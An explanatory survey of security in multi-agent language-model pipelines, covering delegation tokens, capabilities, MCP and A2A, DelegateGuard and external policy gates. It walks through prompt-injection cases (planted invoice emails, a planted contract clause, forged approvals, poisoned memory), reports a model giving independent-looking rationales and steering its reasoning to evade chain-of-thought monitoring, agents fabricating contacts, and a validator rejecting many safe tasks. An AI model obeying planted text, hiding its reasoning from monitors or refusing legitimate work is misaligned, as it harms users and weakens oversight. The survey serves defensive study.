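### Errors that later agents leave in place

Agents' honest errors provide some evidence of how well other agents check the work they receive. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the planner's, and a critic gave the final answer after seeing both. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answer at every stage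 with the correct one.

Across 5,384 runs, the planner was wrong 901 times, and the published accuracies imply that about 690 final answers were wrong. The later agents therefore reduced errors by about 23%, so Reid and colleagues somewhat understate the reduction when they call it only a small fraction. Most of it came in chains where GPT-4o, the weakest planner, went first. When Gemini went first, the chains finished with about as many errors as the planner had made.

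Barrak's later agents could also see the original question and work out the answer themselves, which a finance agent often cannot do. If it receives only "Pay invoice 817", it cannot redo the orchestrator's reading of 40 emails. However, questions with five possible answers poorly represent office work, and developers have since replaced all three models.

The AI Village's imaginary contact list is a messier case. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers let four agents (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models) choose a goal, and they chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Each agent had its own computer and wrote its own memories, and they all shared a chat that visitors could join. The model o3 invented the list, and the other agents tended to accept new "facts" at face value and record them. The search for the list eventually led Claude Opus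 4 to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox, which produced the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk.

In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser tells the agents that some supposedly lost sign-up responses never existed. He thinks one agent hallucinated them and "then you all recorded it to your memory." The agents' memories by then contained several seemingly separate records of a single mistake.

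Neither case involved an attack, so neither measures resistance to one. The AI Village also had no comparison group, and its organisers found that o3 invented things more often than the other agents. But an agent that accepts a colleague's honest error without finding its source would have the same difficulty with a conclusion that an attacker had caused.

### How traditional software shows where a request came from

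An engineer investigating Tymshare's compiler could have paused it at the line that opened the output file and inspected the call stack, the list of functions that had started but not yet finished. The engineer could have followed the stack back to the code that handled the user's command, then confirmed in the source code that the file name came from there. Data-flow tracking can trace such a value automatically.

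A call stack covers one running program, so it ends where that program sends a message to another service. To follow a request across services, engineers commonly give it an identifier that every service copies into its logs. The trail breaks if one service fails to copy the identifier, and a service run by another company may not share its logs. Even a complete trail shows only the route a request took, so at Tymshare it would have shown who named the billing file, but not that he had no right to write to it.

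Engineers can use the same methods on the ordinary software around an agent. They can record which emails the orchestrator opened, what text the model received and which tool it called next. But the model produces the tool call from the text by a calculation over a vast number of learned numerical values. No line of source code would show an engineer that the new bank account affected the call and the other 39 emails did not.

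### Sending the reasoning with the request

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The orchestrator could attach this to its request, so the finance agent would see that the bank account had changed and why the orchestrator had dismissed the change. This could help a great deal with honest errors, but it has several weaknesses as evidence that a request is proper.

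An agent's written reasoning may not match what produced its action. Reid and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is not necessarily faithful, but regard it as one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decision. The model relies partly on this text to reach its answer, and for some tasks it cannot succeed without writing certain steps down.

Recent evidence from OpenAI supports both points. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers changed something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and asked a second model whether the change had influenced the answer. The second model did much better when it could read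 the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers.

Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. In two sets of tests, on patients' opinions in health questions and on destructive actions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In those tests, the change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" in its chain of thought. An orchestrator could fail in the same way if an email swayed it towards a payment and it cited only the due date in its written reasoning.

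OpenAI also tested how well models could control the style or content of their reasoning on request. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked not to think about a history question, Astra described a quiet, sunlit room and then gave the right answer.

This does not mean that Astra routinely hides its reasons. OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary, unrelated text. When a task required written reasoning, Astra did not seem able to hide it, but deciding to pay a routine invoice may require very little. In two sets of tests, Astra's final answers also acknowledged the researchers' hints more often than its predecessor's did.

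The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was "deeply worried" by the decline, because monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now." Other researchers were more concerned about where Astra's looped architecture might lead. In this design, text passes through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. The experts did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

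Other problems would remain even if agents could report their reasoning faithfully. A hostile agent can still invent a careful explanation, and a signature would prove only that the agent sent it. An agent deceived by the planted email can honestly report that the user approved the new account.

The explanation may also spread the attack. If the orchestrator quotes the email in its reasoning, the finance agent reads the planted instruction too, even though the company may have kept that agent away from email to prevent this. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on multi-agent systems, calls this kind of spread "prompt infection" because the hostile text can pass from agent to agent like a computer virus.

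Finally, the orchestrator may have read salary records or another client's correspondence during the same task. Reid and colleagues advise giving agents only the information they may pass on, which conflicts with sending a full account of what shaped a decision. To remove the private parts, the orchestrator would have to judge what each recipient may see. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that models get worse at withholding information as conversations grow longer.

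A narrower option is to send the restrictions without the reasoning. Sun and colleagues added four items to their weakened handoffs: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, the instruction to stop was enough by itself, while stating only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%.

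Telling the executor to check for visible authorisation, without changing the handoffs, also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. Every task had an unmet condition, so these results do not show how often this instruction would delay legitimate work. The fuller handoffs also relied on correct information from the original record, which a deceived orchestrator might not supply.

### Finding the cause afterwards

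Suppose the company discovers a month later that the new account belonged to a thief. The finance agent's log contains a valid request from the orchestrator and a payment within its limit, and the orchestrator's log contains a valid request from the user. Both records look normal, so investigators have to work out where the improper instruction entered.

Reid and colleagues describe several ways that tracing a harm to its cause can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. To help with missing records, they recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received, but better logging cannot identify a single culprit when there isn't one. If several agents share one account, investigators may not even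 be able to establish whose authority an action used.

Barrak's method blames a wrong final answer on the earliest agent whose mistake went uncorrected. This works well for multiple-choice questions because the researcher has the correct answer for every stage. After a theft, the company knows the payment was wrong but has no answer key for whether the orchestrator should have trusted a particular email.

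Investigators could instead remove one email and run the orchestrator again. If it stops requesting the payment, the email probably mattered. Raza and colleagues warn that randomness in models' output makes their behaviour hard to repeat and audit, so one run would prove little. Running the orchestrator 20 times without each of 40 emails, and 20 times with all of them, would take 820 runs. These runs could still miss two emails that each had the same effect, because removing either would leave the other. The test also requires the original model, instructions and documents, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the investigation.

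### Asking the user

The finance agent could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the user whether she wants the payment. She knows what she meant, so her answer can supply information the message lacked. The agent has to ask her through a channel the orchestrator does not control, since a deceived orchestrator might answer on her behalf.

Calling her about every payment is expensive. At a rate of 1 tainted request in 200, she would answer about 199 unnecessary questions for each useful one. If each costs $10 of her time, always catches a tainted request and prevents the loss of the whole payment, it saves money on average only when:

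0.005 × payment > $10

A call is therefore justified for payments above $2,000. For a $4,800 payment, the expected loss without a call is $24. If the finance agent asks only about requests that use new bank accounts, where the earlier example put the chance of taint at 23.2%, the threshold falls to about $43. But the agent would then miss tainted requests that use an existing account.

The calculation also assumes that she answers carefully, which becomes less likely as she gets more requests. If she caught only half of the tainted requests, the $2,000 threshold would double. Waiting for her answer also holds up the agent's task, particularly if she is asleep or on leave.

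She may also be unable to answer. In the board-meeting example, she may never have thought about which sales figures the task needed. Even a question she understands may omit the important fact. If the finance agent asks whether she wants to pay Northgate $4,800, she might remember the invoice and agree. The agent has no reason to mention that the account is new unless it has compared the account with the company's records.

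## Can the user's authority be carried along the chain of agents?

The finance agent could interrupt the user less often if each request came with evidence of what she had authorised. Web services already exchange such evidence as tokens, pieces of data that a trusted server issues and other programs can verify. Many use OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user authorise a program to act for her on another service without giving the program her password. The difficulty with agents is keeping the token tied to what she had authorised after several of them have handled the task.

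### Naming the user and the agent in one token

OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, lets an agent trade a token it has received for a new one that names both the user and the agent. In the invoice system, this would work as follows:

1. The user signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the orchestrator a token with the user as its subject.
2. The orchestrator sends this token back to the server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token to use with the finance agent.
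3. The server checks both and issues a token that keeps the user as the subject and adds the orchestrator as the actor.
4. The finance agent makes the same kind of exchange before it contacts the payment service. The user is still the subject, the finance agent is now the actor, and the orchestrator remains on record as the previous actor.
5. The payment service verifies the server's signature and reads the names.

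AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from a project that develops identity software for agents, includes a sample token of this kind. Its subject is a user's email address, followed by the identifiers of two agents, one nested inside the other.

Suppose the finance agent skipped step 4 and contacted the payment service with a token in its own name.

| Token | Subject | Actors | Highest payment the service would allow |
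|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged | User | Finance agent, orchestrator | $5,000, the lower of the user's and the finance agent's limits |
| In the finance agent's name | Finance agent | None | $50,000 |

With the second token, the payment service can check only the finance agent's own authority, so a $12,000 payment would pass. Its log would also attribute the payment to the finance agent without naming the user. Forwarding the user's original token unchanged would preserve her name, but every agent in the chain could then do everything that token allowed, and the payment service couldn't identify which agent had acted.

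*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares nine identity and authorisation standards. It concludes that token exchange records the delegation chain and supports short-lived tokens, but only partly ensures that authority narrows at each step. The server that issues the tokens could make each one as broad as the last. The recorded chain also shows only who took part, not whether the user wanted a particular payment.

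### Tokens that can only become narrower

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time it passes to someone else. Some tokens enforce this by letting any holder add restrictions but not remove them. The best-known design, the macaroon, dates from 2014. It uses a function called HMAC, which calculates a short value from a secret key and a message so that nobody can work backwards from the value to the key.

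The payment service keeps a secret key K. It starts with an identifier for the token, and each restriction c₁, c₂, c₃ changes the value that accompanies it:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)

A holder receives the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest value. An agent with s₂ can add a third restriction because it can use s₂ to calculate s₃. To remove the second restriction, it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The payment service knows K, so it can recalculate the whole sequence and then check the request against every restriction.

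Here the user passes a token to the orchestrator, which passes a narrower one to the finance agent, which passes a still narrower one to a sub-agent that submits payments:

| Holder | Restrictions added | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Payments up to $5,000; expires at 6 p.m. | Reading invoices and paying any supplier up to $5,000 today |
| Finance agent | Payments only; Northgate only | Paying Northgate up to $5,000 today |
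| Payment sub-agent | Invoice 817 only; up to $4,800 | Paying up to $4,800 on invoice 817 today |

If the sub-agent added "up to $10,000", the limit would still be $4,800, the lowest of the three figures, because a payment has to satisfy every restriction. The agents can narrow the token without contacting the issuing server, whereas token exchange needs a server at every step.

Attenuation limits what a deceived sub-agent can do, but it protects less when an agent higher in the chain is deceived. An orchestrator that accepts a planted invoice as genuine can write restrictions to match it. The finance agent would then receive a narrow, valid token for the wrong payment.

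A macaroon is also normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. Engineers can tie a token to a key that only the intended agent holds, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. As Gallo points out, this restricts who may present the token, but the legitimate holder can still use it for an unrelated request.

### What MCP and A2A require

Two specifications govern much of the traffic that could carry these tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another.

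In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the latest found, *Authorization Security Considerations* sets strict rules on forwarding tokens. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token that was not issued for it. A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. To call that service, it needs a separate token issued by the service's own authorisation server.

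These rules stop a token meant for one server from working at another, but they don't specify whose identity the separate token should carry. A server could comply by using either an exchanged token that preserves the user's identity or a token issued solely in the server's own name.

The same document directly addresses one form of the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service using a single identity. Such a server must get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it sends her to the outside service for authorisation. Otherwise, an attacker's client could exploit the shared identity to gain access she never approved.

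These requirements apply only where developers implement authorisation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the specification, while those that exchange text with a program on the same computer should not. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

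A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation but leaves each agent's developer to define what the check allows. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can pause a task and ask for authority it lacks. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause its own task, and the request travels up the chain until it reaches a person.

According to AGNTCY, A2A does not define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The current working draft leaves these to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol. It also warns developers not to assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

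An A2A message also has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. A program that enforces rules about named tools therefore has no tool name to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation in advance. Since a deceived or hostile sender could declare anything, the declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to request. The receiving agent would still have to check what it actually did.

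AGNTCY promotes its own identity service in the guide. Administrators can use the service to decide which tools an agent may call and which calls need approval. AGNTCY acknowledges that the service does not yet issue tokens tied to a particular task, and the guide's sample token illustrates what one might contain. To address the same gap, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an early proposal that is not a standard, would reuse the actor field from token exchange to record chains of agents.

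### What agent frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined the MCP specification and three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They asked whether each would confine an agent whose model an attacker fully controlled. Their eight requirements included a chain traceable to a person, authority that narrows at each hop, tokens tied to their holder, quick revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

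| System | How they examined it | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Short-lived tokens; others in part |

In the three frameworks, a hijacked agent can call tools outside its task unless the developer has added a control to prevent it. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the control is missing rather than broken. MCP did better because it ties tokens to particular servers, but it had no way to narrow authority at each hop or record delegation between agents.

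Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that combines the existing techniques. It issues a narrower token at each hop, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. The broker withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

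The figure of 8,100 depends on the size of the simulated environment. The more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach under the broker did not grow with that size. The paper also reports that the broker blocks confused deputies, but it can do so only when the misuse falls outside the delegated authority. A deceived agent that misuses an action it has permission to take would pass every check.

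The evidence has other limits. It was gathered without a live language model, and the code is not public. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their ratings of MCP are also inconsistent. In one table, MCP gets partial credit for rotating keys and revoking access but none for audit records, while in another these ratings are reversed. The main finding about the frameworks has some independent support. Dantuluri and Sundi cite an audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that an overlapping set of frameworks had no default check on individual tool calls.

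### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed form of attenuation for agents that handle private data. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker agent, and a clause planted in the contract tells the worker to send the confidential terms to an outside address.

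Before any agent starts, a trusted component called the adapter converts the user's task into a grant, using templates in the prototype. A grant has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the purpose, such as summarising a contract. L is the set of data labels the agent may handle, O the operations it may perform, and S the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether anyone has revoked the grant.

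A program outside the model checks each proposed action and allows it only if the right agent is acting, the purpose is within p, the operation is in O, the data's labels are in L, and the destination is in S. Every grant in the chain, from the user's to this one, must also still be active.

When an agent delegates, the new grant's purpose must fall within the old grant's purpose. Its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the old ones, and its d must be lower. In the contract example, the orchestrator may read, transform, send and delegate, and it may send data internally or to the user. The formatting worker may only transform data and send it to the user, so it can't send anything to the outside address even if it follows the planted clause.

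In the first test by Tran-Truong and colleagues, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. They acknowledge that this was a check of the implementation, because every attack broke a rule that the program enforces by design. Two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, proposed the attacker's action in 44 and 42 of the 45 cases.

In longer exchanges between agents using the larger of these models, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. All 45 legitimate tasks still finished. The nine leaks came from tasks in which an agent reviewed code containing an undisclosed security flaw and had permission to post review comments that outsiders could read.

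A harder set of 26 attacks included many that stayed within the agent's permissions:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked a secret | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list. But in ten other cases, it refused actions that the list permitted. In five of these, an agent tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination, and in the other five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task.

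Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this kind of check cannot prevent the remaining leaks. If a rule ignores the content and quantity of a message and permits an agent to post harmless comments where outsiders can read them, it also permits the agent to post a secret there, because the rule's inputs are the same in both cases. They conclude that systems need a separate control on content for such destinations.

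DelegateGuard also depends on the adapter to turn a user's request into the right permissions, because it does not infer the user's intentions from free text. When the initial grant included one outside address, added "for convenience", 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded, although the program that checked actions had not changed.

### Proof-of-Continuity

A token shows what its holder may do, but an agent may hold several tokens as well as permissions of its own. The finance agent could receive a request that carries the user's $5,000 limit and pay it with its own $50,000 permission. Gallo's Proof-of-Continuity is designed to prevent this by tying every action to the chain of requests that caused it and allowing only the authority passed down that chain.

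Let C₀ be the authority the user selects when she starts a task, which may be less than everything she is allowed to do. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the authority at each later step. Every step has to meet two conditions:

1. It has evidence that it continues the step before it, which Gallo calls a Proof of Relationship.
2. Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so its authority is no greater than that of the step before.

Together, these conditions mean that no action in the chain can use authority missing from C₀. If an agent drops a permission at one step, later agents can't restore it.

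The sender check would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its statistics. Gallo's model also deals with this problem, by treating that write as the start of a separate chain with the compiler as its origin. A request to put debugging output in the billing file still belongs to the user's chain, which lacks the necessary authority.

Gallo proves that a system cannot have all three of these properties: it ignores the history of a request when making decisions, it lets deputies hold authority of their own alongside that of the request, and it is safe from confused deputies. Without the history, a proper and an improper request for the same action look alike, which is also why own-authority checks fail. Deputies need their own permissions in most real systems, so Gallo gives up the first property and lets decisions depend on history. On this account, existing remedies that work,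 such as one-time values and tokens tied to a context, work by bringing some of the history back into the decision.

The paper reports no experiments and does not specify how to construct the evidence that links one step to the next. This omission matters for agents because, as Gallo concedes, a deceived agent could classify a requested action as one it had started itself. The finance agent could then start a new chain from its own permissions, in which a $12,000 payment would be valid. The model also covers only simple chains, although an orchestrator often divides a task among several agents and combines their reports.

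The theorem that confused deputies are impossible applies to the narrow sense of the term. The chain starts with the user, not with the outsider whose email influenced it. If C₀ includes paying invoices of up to $5,000, a planted $4,800 invoice can lead to a payment that meets both conditions at every step.

### The invoice example with tokens

Suppose the user again asks for a summary of the invoices in her inbox. The system gives the orchestrator a token that permits only reading. The outsider's email still deceives the orchestrator, which asks the finance agent to pay $4,800. To make the payment, the finance agent has to present authority derived from that token, and the payment service rejects the request because the token doesn't cover payments.

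This protection does not depend on how persuasive the email is or how many emails the attacker sends. It works only if someone has translated "summarise" into read-only access and the payment service refuses to accept the finance agent's own permissions in place of the token.

Now suppose the user says, "Pay what is due." The token has to permit payments, and she may not know which ones are due. The inbox contains a genuine invoice for $4,800 and a planted one for the same amount.

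| Test | Genuine invoice | Planted invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The token is valid and names the user | pass | pass |
| The token permits payments | pass | pass |
| The amount is within the user's limit | pass | pass |
| Authority narrowed or stayed the same at every hop | pass | pass |
| The company owes the money | yes | no |

Nothing in the token distinguishes the two invoices, because the user issued it before anyone had read them. The company could limit payments to suppliers and bank accounts already in its records. This would block many planted invoices, but it would also delay genuine bills from new suppliers. An invoice that names a real supplier and its usual account, but is for work never done, would still pass this check.

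The system could also issue a separate token for each invoice after reading the inbox, but someone or something then has to choose which invoices get one. If the orchestrator chooses, the attacker's email has already influenced the decision. If an employee or a program chooses by comparing invoices with purchase orders, the protection comes from that comparison, and the token only carries the result to the payment service.

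Surapani and colleagues propose using the provenance graph to check whether the content that led to an action was allowed to trigger it, which tokens don't establish. In this example, however, both invoices came from outside by email, so provenance can distinguish them only if the company also has a reliable record of who may bill it and for what.

### Do capabilities already solve the problem?

Advocates of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and authorise its use, see the trouble with agents as a return of ambient authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security company Semgrep, describes a program connected to four servers, for files, a database, email and a command line. The model has access to all of their tools at once, so a hostile email can lead it to run a command. Nothing restricts a request that began in an email to the email tools.

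The proposed solution is to give an agent only the capabilities it needs for its task, instead of access to everything its user can reach. In Semgrep's example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly reports, and the agent requests and receives permission to read one folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the server rejects the request because the agent has no capability for deletion. Operating systems have used capabilities since the 1980s, and Semgrep has proposed adding a similar exchange to A2A.

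This argument is convincing for a large class of attacks. It applies to the first invoice task and probably to the ServiceNow test, where an agent working on one ticket copied text from another. If the agents had received a capability for only the first ticket, they could not have opened the second, no matter how the hostile text described it.

But capabilities solve only part of the confused deputy problem. They stop a requester from naming a resource that it has no right to use. When a deputy holds several capabilities and chooses among them by reading text, the requester can influence the choice without using a capability to name anything. In the task "pay what is due", the finance agent legitimately holds the means to pay many suppliers, and the outsider's text influences which payment it makes. Rajani and colleagues described the same weakness in ordinary programs as implicit designation.

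Specialists in capabilities recognise this limit. In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion from July 2026, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that one can, since a deputy may store its capabilities in a table and let its client choose among them. A deputy that uses only the capability its client provides cannot be confused in this way, because the client must already have had the right to use it. An agent that holds a dozen tools and reads untrusted text resembles the deputy with the table.

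In the same discussion, Mark Miller is more favourable to capabilities. He says a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities that others give it, but calls this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet. He thinks most of these are still not vulnerable, though this simple argument cannot prove it. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to do something that none of them allows separately. Douglas Crockford adds that no system can stop a program from compromising its own security, but that capabilities make it easier to reason about what might happen.

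Miller's reassurance applies less well to agents than to the programs he probably has in mind, because no reviewer can read in advance the rules a language model uses to choose a capability. The advocates' better reply is that an agent should hold so few capabilities that a bad choice does little harm. That works when the task identifies its resources in advance, such as summarizing one folder, but less well when the agent must find the right resource as part of the task.

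Capabilities therefore remove the part of the problem that comes from ambient authority and limit the rest. In the second invoice task, they can prevent the finance agent from exceeding $5,000 or changing salaries, but the agent must still decide which invoices are real.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

Suppose the user tells the orchestrator at 2 p.m. to pay what is due, notices a suspicious email at 2.05 and cancels the task. The orchestrator has already given the finance agent a list of invoices, and the finance agent begins the next payment at 2.20. If the finance agent's token is valid until 6 p.m. and the payment service checks only the token's signature, limits and expiry time, the payment will go through.

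Many frameworks queue work, so an agent may start a job after someone has cancelled the task behind it. Tran-Truong and colleagues designed DelegateGuard for this case. Revoking a grant in DelegateGuard also revokes every grant derived from it. The program checks the whole chain before each action, so the finance agent's attempt at 2.20 would fail. The agent would have to make all its payments through DelegateGuard, since a direct connection to the bank would bypass the check.

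Other designs have different drawbacks. If tokens expire after five minutes, a cancelled task can continue for at most five minutes, but an agent on a long task has to keep renewing them. A revocable proxy, which Semgrep recommends, passes requests to the real resource until its owner switches it off. This ends access immediately, but the proxy has to be available whenever an agent needs the resource. AGNTCY's service looks up the current policy at each call, so an administrator's change can apply to the next call without waiting for a token to expire.

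Companies still don't agree on what cancellation means. The A2A specification has an operation for cancelling a task, but states that "success is not guaranteed", for example because the task may already have finished. It also hides each agent's internal workings from the others, so the user's company may be unable to confirm that a partner's sub-agents have stopped. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should block only new steps, invalidate authority that agents have not used yet, or cancel the whole chain. IETF's *AAP* (2026), another early proposal, would require news of a revocation to reach the participating organisations within a fixed time.

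MCP has a related gap in its new Tasks extension for long-running work. Mindgard (2026), a security company, searched the extension's text and found no mention of an owner or a principal. The extension allows a server to use a task's identifier as a bearer token for the data it has stored. On such a server, anyone who obtained the identifier could use it, because the specification defines no owner to check them against.

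Stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate operations, and the user needs both. Reid and colleagues warn that a sub-agent may keep running after its supervisor stops, which is most serious when the sub-agent has permissions of its own. Revoking the user's token would not stop a finance agent from making payments if it could still use its own $50,000 limit. If every permission it could use for her task came from her token, it might keep running after she cancelled, but it could make no further payments. She would still have to recover any money it had sent before 2.05 from the recipients.

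## Can a check outside the agents contain one that has been deceived?

A token restrains an agent only if some program refuses actions the token does not cover. More generally, security engineers let agents propose actions and have a separate component decide whether each one may run. The component takes no instructions from the agents' text, so an email that deceives an agent does not automatically deceive the component. These engineers expect attackers to deceive an agent sometimes, and try to limit what it can do afterwards.

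Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes this arrangement in network operations, where a model reads support tickets and system logs and drafts changes to live equipment but cannot apply them. A gate checks each draft against written rules, refers changes that could do wide damage to a person, and introduces changes in stages so that engineers can reverse them. The article draws on a 2026 survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which identifies confused-deputy behaviour as the main security risk in this work. Because a gate that blocked every change would be safe but useless, the survey recommends limits on excessive blocking as well as on unsafe actions.

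Every action has to pass through the gate. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does not treat an instruction to seek approval before paying as equivalent to a gate, because a deceived finance agent can ignore the instruction. The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as its own password for the payment service.

### A test with a compromised reviewer

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether a gate still works after the agent in front of it has failed. They built a chain of four agents:

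1. The Supervisor passes on the task.
2. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
3. The Validator reviews the task and approves or rejects it.
4. The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, a version of Gemma 4. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. When enforcement was on, the Executor required a signed token valid for one task and one use. It also consulted a separate policy check on whether the action was allowed.

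In one attack, the team simulated poisoned shared memory by replacing the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary without learning where it came from.

| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks that ran | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | None | 100% | 0% |
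| Poisoned memory | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token, policy check and filter | 0% | 7.4% |

With poisoned memory, the Validator stayed compromised throughout, but enforcement stopped every unsafe action. Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two protections separately, using one seed. The policy check alone stopped everything, but the token alone gave no protection because the attacker could sign a valid one. They write that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". Tokens should still help against an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment did not measure this.

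The forged approval failed for a different reason. The Validator flagged it as suspicious and rejected every unsafe task, so no unsafe action ran even without enforcement. But it also rejected about half of the safe tasks. The rejection rate for safe tasks fell from 59.3% to 49.1% with enforcement, but this was because the Validator's judgement varied. Enforcement could not have lowered the rate, since the token and the policy check can only block what the Validator has approved. The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 28% to 70%.

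The filter was one more call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that somebody had already approved the task. It reduced blocked safe trials from 53 to 8 out of 108. However, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, up from none, and the policy check stopped all three.

These results give some support to relying on a model's judgement. The Validator rejected the unsafe tasks without a written rule, and the filter recovered work that no policy check could have. But the results also show why a model's judgement shouldn't be the last defence. It gave no protection once the attacker had replaced the reviewer. Its perfect record against the forged approval came partly from general suspicion, since it made mistakes once the obvious forgery was gone.

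The experiment used only one model and one arrangement of agents. The 100% figure for poisoned memory was guaranteed because the replacement routine approved everything. The forged approval was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have deceived the Validator. The main policy also copied the labels that the team used to grade the trials. A second policy, written by hand without the labels, also stopped every unsafe action, but the same people wrote both that policy and the tasks.

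That second policy read only the proposed action and the data it would touch, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. So in these tasks, a policy could tell safe actions from unsafe ones without knowing what the user had asked for. Judging the $4,800 payment requires that knowledge, so this kind of policy, which amounts to an own-authority check with fewer permissions, would not be enough.

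### Policies for a single task

One way to include the user's request is to write a new policy for each task. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the request and the tools' documentation and writes the policy before the agent starts work. A program then checks every tool call against the policy. If it blocks a call, it notifies the agent, which can try something else without interrupting the user.

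The model that writes the policy has not yet read any email, so no email can influence it. For a summary request, the policy should have the same effect as a read-only token, although the model can still misread the request.

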